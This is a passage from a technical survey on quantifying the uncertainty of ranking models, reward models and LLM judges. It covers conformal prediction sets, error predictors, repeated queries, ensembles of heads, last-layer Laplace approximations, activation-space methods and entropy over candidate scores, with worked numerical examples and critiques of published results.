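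One test used 10,000 pictures of dishes, 2,000 of which had a known order of preference. The sets contained between 31% and 41% of all ranks, depending on the ranking model, so an average dish could be anywhere within a range of more than 3,000 ranks.

Part of this width comes from assuming the worst for every labelled item. *Distribution-informed Efficient Conformal Prediction for Full Ranking* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the exact probability of each possible rank, like the 60%, 30% and 10% above. The method works out the distribution of each labelled item's error, averages these distributions, and takes the threshold from the average. The paper proves that the resulting sets are never larger than those of the earlier method. The table gives its results for one ranking model, RankNet, with the error measured in ranks. The last column shows what standard conformal prediction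 would achieve if the true ranks of the labelled items were known.

| Data | Earlier method, share of all ranks | New method, share of all ranks | New method, coverage | True ranks known, share of all ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 41.4% | 26.7% | 95.1% | 22.1% |
| Dishes | 57.4% | 53.3% | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| Solubility of molecules | 69.8% | 62.4% | 90.5% | 62.6% |
| Anime films and series | 84.2% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 80.9% |

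The largest saving, 36%, is on the synthetic data, where there were only 100 labelled items for 500 new ones. On the real data the new method does about as well as one that knows the true ranks, so better statistics could hardly shrink the sets further. What remains is the error of the ranking model. The true rank of a new item is equally likely to be any rank, so a fixed list of 90% of the ranks would have 90% coverage without any model at all. Against that, sets that contain 81% of the ranks are not much of an achievement. (The dish sets are wider than in the earlier test because Liao and colleagues used a larger collection and added noise to the preferences.)

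To find candidates for the top K items, Fermanian and colleagues suggest keeping every item whose rank set contains a rank of K or better. With sets as wide as those for anime, this would keep most of the list.

Both methods are for one long list with a partly known order. With many short lists, such as four answers per request, it is simpler to treat each request as one example. Suppose reviewers have found the best answer for 99 past requests, and the model had ranked it first in 75 of them, second in 17 and lower in 7. The 90th smallest of these ranks is 2. If the past and new requests are exchangeable, the model's top two answers to a new request include the best one with at least 90% probability. A reviewer can then leave the other two unread, though the number to read is the same for every request.

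### Intervals for language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to rate a text from 1 to 5 in place of a person. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods on such ratings. They recorded the log-probability that the model gave to each possible rating and used these five numbers to predict the human rating and its interval. This requires the model's supplier to reveal the log-probabilities, not just the rating. They calibrated on half of each dataset, tested on the other half, and repeated the split 30 times.

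R2CCP, which learns a whole distribution of ratings from the log-probabilities, had the best balance of coverage and width. Kumar and colleagues also used it. The table shows its results for a 90% target, before rounding to whole ratings. Widths can range from 0 to 4.

| Study | Judge | Task | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Factual consistency of summaries | 90.9% | 0.69 |
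| Sheng and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Coherence of summaries | 89.6% | 2.62 |
| Sheng and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Reasoning in school mathematics | 85.1% | 2.15 |
| Kumar and colleagues | LLaVA-Critic-7B | 14 visual tasks | 90.0% | 3.05 |
| Kumar and colleagues | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Image captions | 89.9% | 0.68 |

An interval 3.05 wide on a scale from 1 to 5 rules out very little. The same judge and method gave intervals less than a quarter as wide on captions, where several people had rated each item and the task was uniform. On the 14 visual tasks, only one person had rated each answer, so the intervals also had to cover that rater's idiosyncrasies. Wide intervals can therefore reflect noisy labels as well as a weak judge.

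Coverage fell short on the reasoning tasks, for which Sheng and colleagues had only about 200 examples each. With CHR, one of the other methods, it was between 69% and 82%. They suggest that the small samples led to poor calibration. But the theorem holds for any sample size, so small samples should make coverage vary between splits without lowering its average. Coverage may have fallen short because the methods used the same labels to fit their predictions and to set the threshold, which would make the errors look smaller than they are on new answers. Coverage rose towards 90% with more calibration data, which fits this explanation.

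Rounding the ends of each interval to whole numbers improved coverage. People give whole ratings, so an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3. Rounded to run from 2 to 4, it is only slightly wider but contains three ratings. After such adjustments, coverage for one method and judge on a reasoning task rose from 86% to 96%.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used a simpler design on some of the same summaries. They took the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the human one as the error, and listed every rating within the threshold distance of the judge's. Coverage met the target for all four judges and all four criteria, but the lists contained between 2.8 and 5.0 of the five ratings on average. For fluency, GPT-4o mini's lists averaged 4.99 ratings, so they excluded almost nothing. Gupta and Kumar advise scepticism about fluency scores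 from any judge.

Sheng and colleagues obtained intervals only 0.92 wide with the same judge and criterion. The difference probably comes from how the two designs treat a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. In Sheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores missed the human ratings by an average of 1.98 points. The interval midpoints missed by only 0.49, because the method used the human labels to correct the offset. Gupta and Kumar's design leaves the offset in, which widens every list. It therefore makes sense to calibrate a judge's scores before building intervals around them.

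A judge can have narrow intervals and still rank poorly. If almost all summaries are fluent, a method that predicts the same high rating for every summary will have small errors and narrow intervals but cannot order the summaries. Even after the correction, the rank correlation between the midpoints and the human fluency ratings was only 0.33. Kumar and colleagues found the reverse on questions about charts, where the judge's scores had the highest correlation with human ratings of all 14 tasks (0.51) but the intervals were 3.08 wide. Someone who only needs the order of the answers can still use such a judge.

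Gupta and Kumar propose using the size of the list as a warning sign for individual texts. Across all judges and criteria, it had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual error. Within a single criterion, the correlation was only between −0.01 and 0.34, so most of the overall figure comes from differences between criteria. The correlation is weaker within a criterion because the size of the list depends only on how close the score is to the end of the scale. With a threshold of 2, a score of 3 gives a list of all five ratings, a score of 4 gives four and a score of 5 gives three. A user who reviewed the texts with the longest lists would therefore be reviewing those with middling scores. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to give long lists to the same texts, and took this as a sign that those texts are hard to judge, but judges that give similar scores would produce the same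 pattern.

Combining several judges has not clearly helped. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, averaged the intervals of three judges and calibrated the result again. The coverage and widths were close to the averages for the three judges individually. The second calibration should guarantee 90% coverage, so the 74% reported for one reasoning task seems inconsistent with the method as described. Kumar and colleagues found that pooling the log-probabilities of three judges gave wider intervals (3.14) than using the best judge alone (2.85).

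### Models that predict another model's errors

Scaled intervals need an estimate of each item's typical error, which can come from a second model, an error predictor, trained on the first model's errors while the first model stays frozen. The error predictor receives the same input, and often the first model's output, and learns how large the error tends to be.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, did this for classifiers. They marked whether the frozen classifier got each training example right, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the mark. They also used the ensemble to separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to missing data, taking disagreement between the tree models as the sign of missing data. A classifier that has almost memorized its training examples makes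 few mistakes on them, so the ensemble has little to learn from. Using labelled examples that the classifier has never seen avoids this problem.

Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, developed an error predictor for models that output numbers. If f(x) is the frozen prediction for an input x, y the label and g the predicted squared error, their training loss for one example is:

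loss = (y − f(x))² / (2g) + ½ log g

The first term makes the loss large when g is small and the error is large, and the second term increases with g whatever the error. The average loss is lowest when g equals the average squared error for inputs like x.

Their main test used a network that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph of a room. They trained the error predictor on about 3,000 images, a tenth of the network's training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.53, compared with 0.40 for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble was much better at detecting unfamiliar images. The probability that a mirrored image received a higher uncertainty than a normal one was 0.97 for the ensemble and 0.79 for the error predictor. Adding blurred and recoloured images to the predictor's training data markedly improved its results, even though none of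 the added images were mirrored. An error predictor therefore needs training examples in which the frozen model fails in a variety of ways.

The results may not carry over fully to scoring models. The output in this test was a map of distances, and Bramlage and Curio found signs that its structure indicates when the input is unfamiliar to the network. A single score has no such structure, so the error predictor would have to rely more on the input. They also report that the predictor had to be about as complex as the frozen network to predict errors reliably. For a reward model with billions of parameters, that requirement would remove much of the saving over training an ensemble.

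Noisy labels change what an error predictor learns. If the label is the true average rating m(x) plus random noise, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = variance of the noise + (m(x) − f(x))²

The predicted error combines reviewer disagreement, which is aleatoric, with the model's own mistake. Suppose reviewers disagree about answer A with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model's score matches their average. They agree completely about answer C, but the model's score is off by 0.5. The error predictor learns an expected squared error of 0.25 for both, so its output does not show that only C's score is wrong.

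Averaging several ratings per answer reduces the noise. With four independent ratings, the figure for A falls to about 0.06, while C's stays at 0.25. Two ratings are enough to remove the noise on average if the user trains the error predictor on the product of their two errors, as in Johnson and colleagues' correction for probabilities. The product averages 0 for A and 0.25 for C. Individual products vary a lot and can be negative, so this method needs many pairs and a squared-error loss instead of the one above. It also doesn't correct a bias that all the reviewers share, because the error predictor then learns the distance from their opinion, right or wrong.

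## Uncertainty from repeated queries and from the model's internals

A user can estimate uncertainty without training an error predictor, by changing the scoring model's input or some of its internal calculations and measuring how much the score changes. Repeated queries require the least access to the model.

### Scoring the same item several times

A user can submit the same answer again, reword the question, reorder the candidates or replace some of them. The spread of the resulting scores is the uncertainty estimate. For a ranking, the user can instead calculate the rank variance, which measures how much a candidate's position changes across the scorings. Suppose a user rewords the question about the sky four times, and the five versions give these orders:

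ABCD, CABD, ABDC, ABCD, BADC

A's ranks are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.24. C's ranks are 3, 1, 4, 3 and 4, with a variance of 1.2, so C's position is much less stable. Ranks are also unaffected when a reward model's scores include a different arbitrary constant for each wording.

Reordering the candidate answers has no effect on the scores if the model scores each answer separately, but it can have a large effect if a language model reads them together. Rewording the question must preserve its meaning. If one version asks for an explanation for a toddler, a different ranking may be correct. Each repeat takes as much computation as the first scoring, so five versions of a question with four answers require 20 scorings instead of 4.

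A small spread does not mean that the score is right. If a deterministic model scores an unchanged input again, the spread is zero even if the score is badly wrong. Random sampling or small changes to the input produce some spread, but an error common to all the scorings remains hidden:

average squared error = variance of the scores + (average score − true quality)²

If the true quality of C is 1.5 and three scorings give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the variance is 0.007 and the second term is 1.44. More scorings would give a more precise estimate of the variance but no information about the second term. Conformal intervals scaled by the spread would cover such errors on average, but would not show which items have them.

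### The effect of the other candidates

A language model that judges several documents together may judge the same document differently when the others change. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that sea urchins can destroy kelp if no predator controls them. This passage is clearly relevant when paired with one about otters controlling urchins, but if it is paired with one about seals and whales, the model might reject both.

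To measure the effect, they took one relevant document for each query in BRIGHT, a collection of searches that require reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had trained to pick out relevant documents, judged each of these documents in 30 batches. The table gives the variance of the yes-or-no judgment, averaged over the queries.

| Documents per batch | Identical batches | Shuffled order | Shuffled order and new companions |
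|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

In batches of ten, the order of the items accounts for 36% of the total variance, and the choice of which items are batched together accounts for 9%. The rest comes from random sampling of the model's output. Huang and colleagues treat these shares as approximate because the sources of variance are not fully independent.

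The model accepted the relevant document only 26% to 28% of the time, and the same figures show how often it repeated its mistakes. If p is the probability that it accepts the document for a given query, the variance is p(1 − p), which leads to a simple formula:

P(wrong twice) = P(wrong) − average variance

For identical batches of ten, this is 0.72 − 0.062, or about 0.66, so a second judgment would repeat 91% of the mistakes. If the order and the other documents in the batch changed, it would still repeat about 85%. The correct judgments were less stable. A second judgment would reverse 22% of them in identical batches and 42% in new ones. Looking for inconsistent judgments would therefore miss most of the model's errors on these documents.

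Averaging over contexts still improves the ranking. Huang and colleagues define a document's contextual relevance as the probability that the model judges it relevant, averaged over all the batches in which it could appear. Their algorithm, TS-SetRank, estimates this from counts, so a document that the model judges relevant in 6 of 8 batches gets an estimate of (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The algorithm starts with random batches. To choose each later batch, it draws a random value from each document's distribution and takes the ten documents with the highest values. Documents with high or uncertain estimates therefore get more judgments.

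TS-SetRank had 100 calls to the language model to rank 100 documents, in batches of ten. The quality of the first ten results was measured with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1. On BRIGHT, the keyword-based method BM25 scored 0.235, and sorting the documents by the language model's comparisons scored 0.256. Random batches scored 0.287 and the best version of TS-SetRank scored 0.294, so most of the gain came from averaging. Choosing the batches adaptively helped more when fewer calls were available. After 50 calls on BEIR, another collection of search tests, the best adaptive version scored 0.417 and random batches scored 0.393.

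But on Touche-2020, one of the BEIR datasets, BM25 scored 0.441 and every version of repeated judging scored less than 0.30. Averaging removes the effect of the other documents judged alongside a document, but the ranking will still be poor if the judge's average judgments are wrong.

### Consistency compared with logits

Logits usually give more detail than a few repeated answers. In *Beyond Grey-Box Assumptions*, Krasheninnikov, Afolabi and colleagues compared the two as guides to which examples people should label, using six text classification datasets. They chose 20 examples from a training set, labelled them, and included the five most similar to each test question in its prompt.

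With access to logits, they measured uncertainty by how low a probability the model gave its most likely label. Without it, they asked the model for five answers and calculated:

uncertainty = (number of different answers − 1) / 4

The version with logits used base models and the version without logits used instruction-tuned models, so it is fairer to compare each version with random selection than with the other. The table shows average accuracy.

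| Selection of examples | With logits | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.8% | 58.8% |
| Most uncertain | 54.2% | 59.2% |
| Cover-ICL, which also seeks variety | 56.3% | 58.3% |

The best gains over random selection were 1.5 percentage points with logits and 0.4 with consistency. The gain with logits depended heavily on one model, Qwen3-0.6B. In a comparison that left out one of the six datasets, Cover-ICL gained 2.6 points with that model included and 1.1 without it.

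Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that consistency is a less precise signal, which is partly a result of their formula. Five answers get an uncertainty of 0.25 whether they split four to one or three to two between "positive" and "negative". On a task with two labels, the only possible values are 0 and 0.25, so selecting the most uncertain examples can mean choosing among many that are tied. Counting the votes for each label would preserve more information with the same five queries.

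### From logits to a distribution over probabilities

To show how certain a model's probabilities are, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, add a small module that turns its logits into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It has one positive number α for each class:

αᵢ = log(1 + exp(A·zᵢ)) + bᵢ

average probability of class i = αᵢ / (sum of all α)

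Here zᵢ is a logit, A is a positive scale that varies from input to input, and bᵢ is a constant that the module learns. The larger the sum of the α values, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its mean. Suppose a judge's logits for "good" and "bad" are 2 and 0, and both bᵢ values are 1. The probability of "good" is then 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.20 if A = 1, and 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.09 if A = 5.

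The module learns to predict a distribution for A from labelled examples, and the user averages the results over about ten draws. The module reads the original model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its logits, so a service that returns only logits doesn't provide enough access. The method also needs several classes, so it suits a judge that chooses a rating but not a reward model with a single output.

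Chun and colleagues tested the module on image classifiers and on Llama-3.1-8B answering multiple-choice questions. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect, to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On the RACE questions, the module scored 97.6 and a version of the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 97.1, while their accuracy was almost the same. On the OBQA questions, the module scored 97.15, compared with 97.18 for averaging many runs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

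Most of the competing methods damaged the classifier on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, which makes the module's gains there look much larger. Ordinary fine-tuning on the small adaptation set cut accuracy to 46%, while the module kept it at 79.6%. A single scale for all inputs is a fairer comparison because it also leaves the classifier intact. It separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the module when both used the highest class probability, but the module was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

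For each example, training pulls the output towards a Dirichlet distribution with a very large α on the labelled class, around 10,000. The developer chooses that number, so the width of the distribution doesn't literally measure how much the model has learned. Bengs and colleagues' criticism of training on single labels applies here too.

### Several heads on one frozen model

In most reward models, a large language model turns the question and answer into a list of numbers, z, and a small final part, the head, turns z into a score. Someone who can read z can train an ensemble of heads on it, keeping the language model frozen and starting each head from a different random point. The average of the heads' scores is the new score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

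*RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units, and adds a training penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights so that the heads don't all become alike. If z has 4,096 numbers, the heads have about 11 million weights in total, far fewer than the billions in a language model. The language model also runs only once per answer.

All the heads depend on the same representation. If the language model maps a good rhymed answer and a bad one to nearly the same z, every head will give them nearly the same score, and the heads' agreement will look like certainty. An ensemble of separately trained language models could disagree about such a pair.

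Dropout can vary a model's scores with less computation. Cohen and colleagues add two small layers to the end of a document-ranking model and score each document 150 times, switching off different units each time and rerunning only those layers. On one search test, the error in a small BERT model's pairwise ranking probabilities fell from 0.70 to 0.47. However, they trained the ranker with dropout, so the method doesn't give error bars for a ranker trained without it.

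### The last-layer Laplace approximation

Training finds one set of weights for the last layer, but other weights might fit the training data almost as well. The Laplace approximation describes these alternatives with a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on the fitted weights. It is wide in directions where the training loss rises slowly and narrow where the loss rises steeply. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which applies the method to models of benchmark results, computing the Gaussian over all the weights is feasible only for tiny networks, so users restrict it to the last layer.

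For a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, the steps are as follows:

1. For every training comparison, subtract the representation of the losing answer from that of the winning one. Call the difference d.
2. Calculate the model's preference probability p and give the comparison the weight p(1 − p), which is largest for close calls.
3. Combine the comparisons in a matrix H, where λ sets how strongly training pulled the weights towards zero and I is the identity matrix:

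H = λI + sum of p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ

4. Use H to calculate the variance of a new score:

variance of the score = zᵀH⁻¹z

As an example of the formula, suppose the representation has only two numbers, one for clarity and one for rhyme, and λ is 1. Suppose also that the answers differed by 1 in clarity in 400 close comparisons and by 1 in rhyme in 4 others. The entries of H are then 101 for clarity and 2 for rhyme. The score of answer A, with a clarity of 1 and no rhyme, has a standard deviation of 0.10. For answer C, with 1 for both, the standard deviation is 0.71, and 400 more close comparisons with a difference of 1 in rhyme would reduce it to 0.14.

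To find the uncertainty of the gap between two answers' scores, the user replaces z with the difference between the answers' representations. This is usually better for ranking than the uncertainty of a single score, because any part of z that depends only on the question can make a single score's variance very large but cancels out of the gap.

The method requires one pass through the training comparisons and a matrix calculation for each new answer. Applying it to the existing head leaves the raw score unchanged. Preference probabilities move closer to 0.5 because they are averaged over many possible weights. For example, a score gap of 2 normally gives a probability of 0.88, but if the standard deviation of the gap is also 2, the average is about 0.78.

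The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out two limitations. The method assumes that the plausible weights form a single cluster, and it ignores uncertainty in the representation. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) dispute how much the second limitation matters in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* They compared last-layer estimates with estimates that allow small changes to all the weights, on regression, classification and language tasks. The two kinds of estimate were about equally good, and the last-layer version needed much less computation.

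In Wilson and colleagues' theory, which concerns networks with random weights, using all the weights has an advantage only when there are far more data points than units in a layer. Large reward models meet this condition, with millions of comparisons and layers a few thousand units wide. But they report that the advantage disappeared in experiments with trained networks. Both of their estimates cover only small changes around one trained model, so the agreement between the two does not rule out a quite different representation that would fit the data equally well.

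Results on language models are mixed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the Laplace approximation in learning from human preferences. On common-sense questions, *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) found only modest improvements in calibration and in accuracy after leaving out the least confident answers.

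Chun and colleagues report much worse results for Laplace methods, but their comparison may be faulty. On ImageNet, they give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.13 out of 100 for a classifier that was right 70% of the time. Even the worst possible ordering of its predictions would score about 48.

### Gaussian Process Activations

A network passes numbers through activation functions, simple curves applied at each unit. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, add uncertainty to these functions and leave the weights alone. Their method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), works as follows:

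1. Run the training inputs, without labels, through the frozen network and store the numbers entering the activation functions in a chosen layer.
2. Compress the stored points into a smaller set of cluster centres.
3. Replace each activation function with a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves whose average is the original function.
4. For a new input, find the 50 nearest stored points and calculate a variance that grows with the distance from them.
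5. Carry the variance forward through the rest of the network to the output.

The predictions stay exactly the same because the stored points lie on the original curve, so they give no reason to move the average away from it. With only one stored point at distance r, the variance is:

variance = c²·(1 − exp(−r² / ℓ²))

Here c sets the largest possible uncertainty, and ℓ sets the distance over which it grows. The variance is 0 at the stored point, 63% of the maximum at distance ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. The user chooses both numbers from the statistics of the stored points, without checking them against the model's errors. GAPA therefore measures how unfamiliar an input is. If the training data contain thousands of rhymed answers with misleading labels, the model's scores for such answers may be wrong even though the variance is low.

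The method had the best log-likelihood, a measure of how well the predicted distributions fit the outcomes, on three regression tests covering flight delays, taxi trips and song release years. The baselines included ensembles, dropout and several Laplace methods. On a second measure, the method's taxi predictions were worse than the plain network's.

The next test was to tell CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from pictures of house numbers. With a classifier called ResNet-56, the method gave the unfamiliar house-number picture higher uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 photograph in 95.3% of pairs, compared with 92.4% for the plain network and 96.0% for the best Laplace method. It took 3.3 seconds on the test set, compared with 364 for that Laplace method. But its probabilities for the CIFAR-10 photographs were less accurate than those of most Laplace methods.

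Bergna and colleagues also attached GAPA to LLaMA-3.2-3B and tried to distinguish Wikipedia text from general web text, using the disagreement part of the entropy decomposition as the uncertainty estimate. With more than about 1,000 stored points, this estimate did better than the entropy of the model's own probabilities, even when the temperature for those probabilities was chosen to give the best result on the test data. The last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance, which they attribute to a matrix estimate that came out close to zero.

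LLaMA had probably seen similar web text in training, so the text was unfamiliar only relative to the stored Wikipedia passages. A user without a reward model's training data would have the same problem, because the uncertainty estimate would depend on the data they substituted. Memory is another limitation. Storing 100,000 points of 3,072 numbers each (LLaMA's hidden size) takes about 1.2 gigabytes per layer.

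### Which methods change the scorer

Someone who has to keep a validated model can use only some of these methods without changing its ranking.

| Method | What varies | Extra cost per item | Effect on the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | The input or the sampled output | A full scoring for each repeat | None, if the user keeps the first score |
| Evidential Transformation Network | The scale of the logits | A small network | Changes the probabilities |
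| Ensemble of heads | The final layers | Several small networks | Replaces the score |
| Last-layer Laplace on the existing head | The last-layer weights | A matrix calculation | Keeps the score, moves probabilities towards 0.5 |
| Gaussian Process Activations | The activation functions | A search for nearby points and a variance calculation | None |

A user could keep the original score and take only the error bar from an ensemble of heads. But that error bar would measure the spread of the new heads' scores, and the new heads may make different mistakes from the original model.

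*RewardUQ* compares four methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, all of which train something new. Two keep the language model frozen and train either the ensemble of 20 heads or a single linear head with a Laplace approximation. The third trains eight sets of LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the layers of the language model. The fourth fine-tunes a language model directly on preferences, uses its change in log-probability as the score, and varies that score with dropout.

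The comparison sorts the results by whether the model preferred the right answer and whether it was confident. A confident error is a pair in which the wrong answer scored higher and the two ranges did not overlap. With shares of all comparisons, the overall score is:

score = confident and right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, 600 of them confidently, and 50 of its 200 errors are confident. Its score is 0.60/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.58. At this accuracy, one more confident error cancels out about 2.3 more confident right answers. A hospital might want to penalize confident errors far more heavily, which could change how the methods rank.

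The experimenters trained the methods on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The language models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the experimenters tried the adapters and the dropout method only on models of up to 4 billion. The Laplace head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset.

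The language model's size and starting point mattered most. The two methods with frozen representations did much better starting from a Skywork reward model than from a general-purpose Qwen model. When they started from Qwen, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which could adjust the representation during training. Larger models brought diminishing returns, because their confident errors fell more slowly than their confident right answers rose.

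These results also depend on how wide the experimenters made the ranges. They used two standard deviations on each side for the ensemble of heads and half a standard deviation for the Laplace head. To save computing time, they also left the weights p(1 − p) out of the Laplace head's matrix, which makes its standard deviations smaller. A user would need to choose the width again on labelled comparisons before treating a gap between two ranges as a sign of confidence.

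## Entropy over candidate scores

Candidate entropy needs no labels, no repeated queries and no access to the model's internals, only the scores that the model has already given to one list. Zendel, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Entropy-Based Query Performance Prediction for Neural Information Retrieval Systems*, proposed it for document search, as a way to guess how good a result list is before anybody has judged it. With a temperature T included, the softmax and entropy formulas are:

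pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / (exp(s₁ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T))

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The natural logarithm ln gives the entropy in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the sky answers' entropy of 1.48 bits is about 1.03 nats.

### Two lists and their effective numbers

Suppose a model gives four candidates the scores 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The calculation has four steps:

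1. Raise e to the power of each score, which gives 20.09, 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00.
2. Divide each result by the total, 25.45, to get the probabilities 0.789, 0.107, 0.065 and 0.039.
3. Multiply each probability by minus its logarithm, which gives 0.187, 0.239, 0.177 and 0.127.
4. Add these four terms. The entropy is 0.73 nats.

A second list has the scores 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0. Its probabilities are 0.361, 0.326, 0.295 and 0.018, and its entropy is 1.17 nats. The top score is the same in both lists, but in the second, two other candidates score almost as high.

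Few people have a feeling for nats, so it helps to convert the entropy into an effective number of candidates:

effective number = exp(H)

A list of k equally likely candidates has an effective number of k. The first list has an effective number of 2.1 and the second 3.2, so the second is slightly more uncertain than a three-way tie. The four sky answers have an effective number of 2.8.

Ecologists use the same conversion to count species. In a forest where one species dominates, the effective number is far below the number of species present. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, describes the whole family of such measures, known as Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to common items:

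| Measure | Scores 3, 1, 0.5, 0 | Scores 3, 2.9, 2.8, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 4 | 4 |
| exp(H) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 / (sum of squared probabilities) | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 / (highest probability) | 1.3 | 2.8 |

These measures can move in opposite directions. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output nine times. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original. But it relied less on the most common ones, and the measure based on squared probabilities almost doubled. A rise in the entropy of a candidate list is similarly ambiguous, because it can come from more candidates or from closer scores.

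### Lists of different lengths

The entropy of n candidates cannot exceed ln n, which is 1.39 nats for four candidates and 4.61 for a hundred. To compare lists of different lengths, a user can divide by this maximum:

normalised entropy = H / ln n

The normalised entropy is 0.53 for the first list and 0.84 for the second. It always lies between 0 and 1, but it measures uncertainty relative to the length of the list. If two candidates tie for first place and the others have almost no probability, the normalised entropy is 0.50 in a list of four and 0.15 in a list of a hundred, while the effective number is 2 in both. The effective number is therefore more useful to a reviewer who wants to know how many serious rivals there are. Normalised entropy is better for judging how close the scores come to not separating the candidates at all.

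Search engineers had long used the standard deviation of the scores for the same purpose, taking a wide spread as a good sign, but it can give the opposite result from entropy. The standard deviation is 1.14 for the first list and 1.26 for the second, so the second list looks more certain by this measure despite its near-tie, because its one poor candidate scores so far below the rest. Zendel and colleagues also note that if scores range from a to b, the standard deviation cannot exceed half of b − a, however long the list, while the maximum entropy grows with the number of candidates.

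### How temperature changes the comparison

Raising the temperature raises the entropy of any list whose scores are not all equal. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof, in which the rate of increase depends on the variance of the scores, weighted by the current probabilities. If a list of n candidates has a single top score, every entropy between 0 and ln n can be reached at some temperature. The entropy of one list therefore means little unless there is a reason for the choice of temperature.

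Comparisons between lists also depend on it, because the entropies rise at different rates:

| Temperature | Scores 1, 0.9, −10, −10 | Scores 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 nats | 0.0015 nats |
| 1 | 0.69 nats | 1.27 nats |

At a temperature of 0.1, the first list looks far more uncertain, and at 1 the second does. The order changes at about 0.39. Below that, a candidate one point behind has almost no probability, so the only doubt left is between the 1 and the 0.9. Above it, the three candidates with a score of 0 together have enough probability to add more uncertainty than the near-tie does. At the crossing point, the entropy of the second list is rising about 60 times as fast as that of the first. With only two candidates per list, the order cannot change, because the entropy then depends only on the gap divided by the temperature, and the list with the smaller gap is always more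 uncertain.

The probability of the top candidate has the same weakness, as the earlier temperature scaling example showed. Even at a single temperature, it can also rank inputs by uncertainty differently than entropy does. In an example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), one image has probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06. The first has the higher top probability but also the higher entropy, 1.33 nats against 1.25.

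It is less clear how often temperature changes the order in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) works out when two inputs ranked by top probability change places. For each input, the softmax weights of the other classes are summed and divided by the weight of the top class. The inputs change places at a temperature where these two ratios are equal. The paper concludes that this affects only a vanishingly small set of inputs. That seems too strong, because a pair changes places if the ratios cross at any temperature between the old one and the new one, not only if they are equal at the new one.

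Some indirect evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *Entropy Can Flow, or It Can Guide. Be Entropy. LEDFlow* (2026) describes a Sudoku-solving model that uses entropy to decide which cell to fill next. Varying the temperature of that entropy from 0.5 to 2 changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 0.02. The paper's explanation is that temperature mostly preserves the order of the cells, but the experiment did not measure that order.

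### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling fits the temperature to labelled lists by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the candidate that people marked as best in each list. Suppose a hundred past lists each contained two answers with a score gap of 2, and the higher-scoring answer was the best in 73 of them. A temperature of 1 would give that answer a probability of 0.88, which is too high. The fitted temperature is about 2, which gives a probability of 0.73.

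The gaps vary in real lists, but the cross-entropy as a function of 1/T still has no local minimum other than the global one, so any standard search finds the best temperature. The exception is a sample in which the model always ranked the best candidate first. The cross-entropy then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and every list ends up with an entropy of zero. If this happens because the sample is small, the model will look far more certain than it should. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping the temperature at 1 or above.

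Their analysis also shows what the fit achieves. At the fitted temperature, two averages over the labelled lists are equal:

average candidate entropy = average of −ln p(best candidate)

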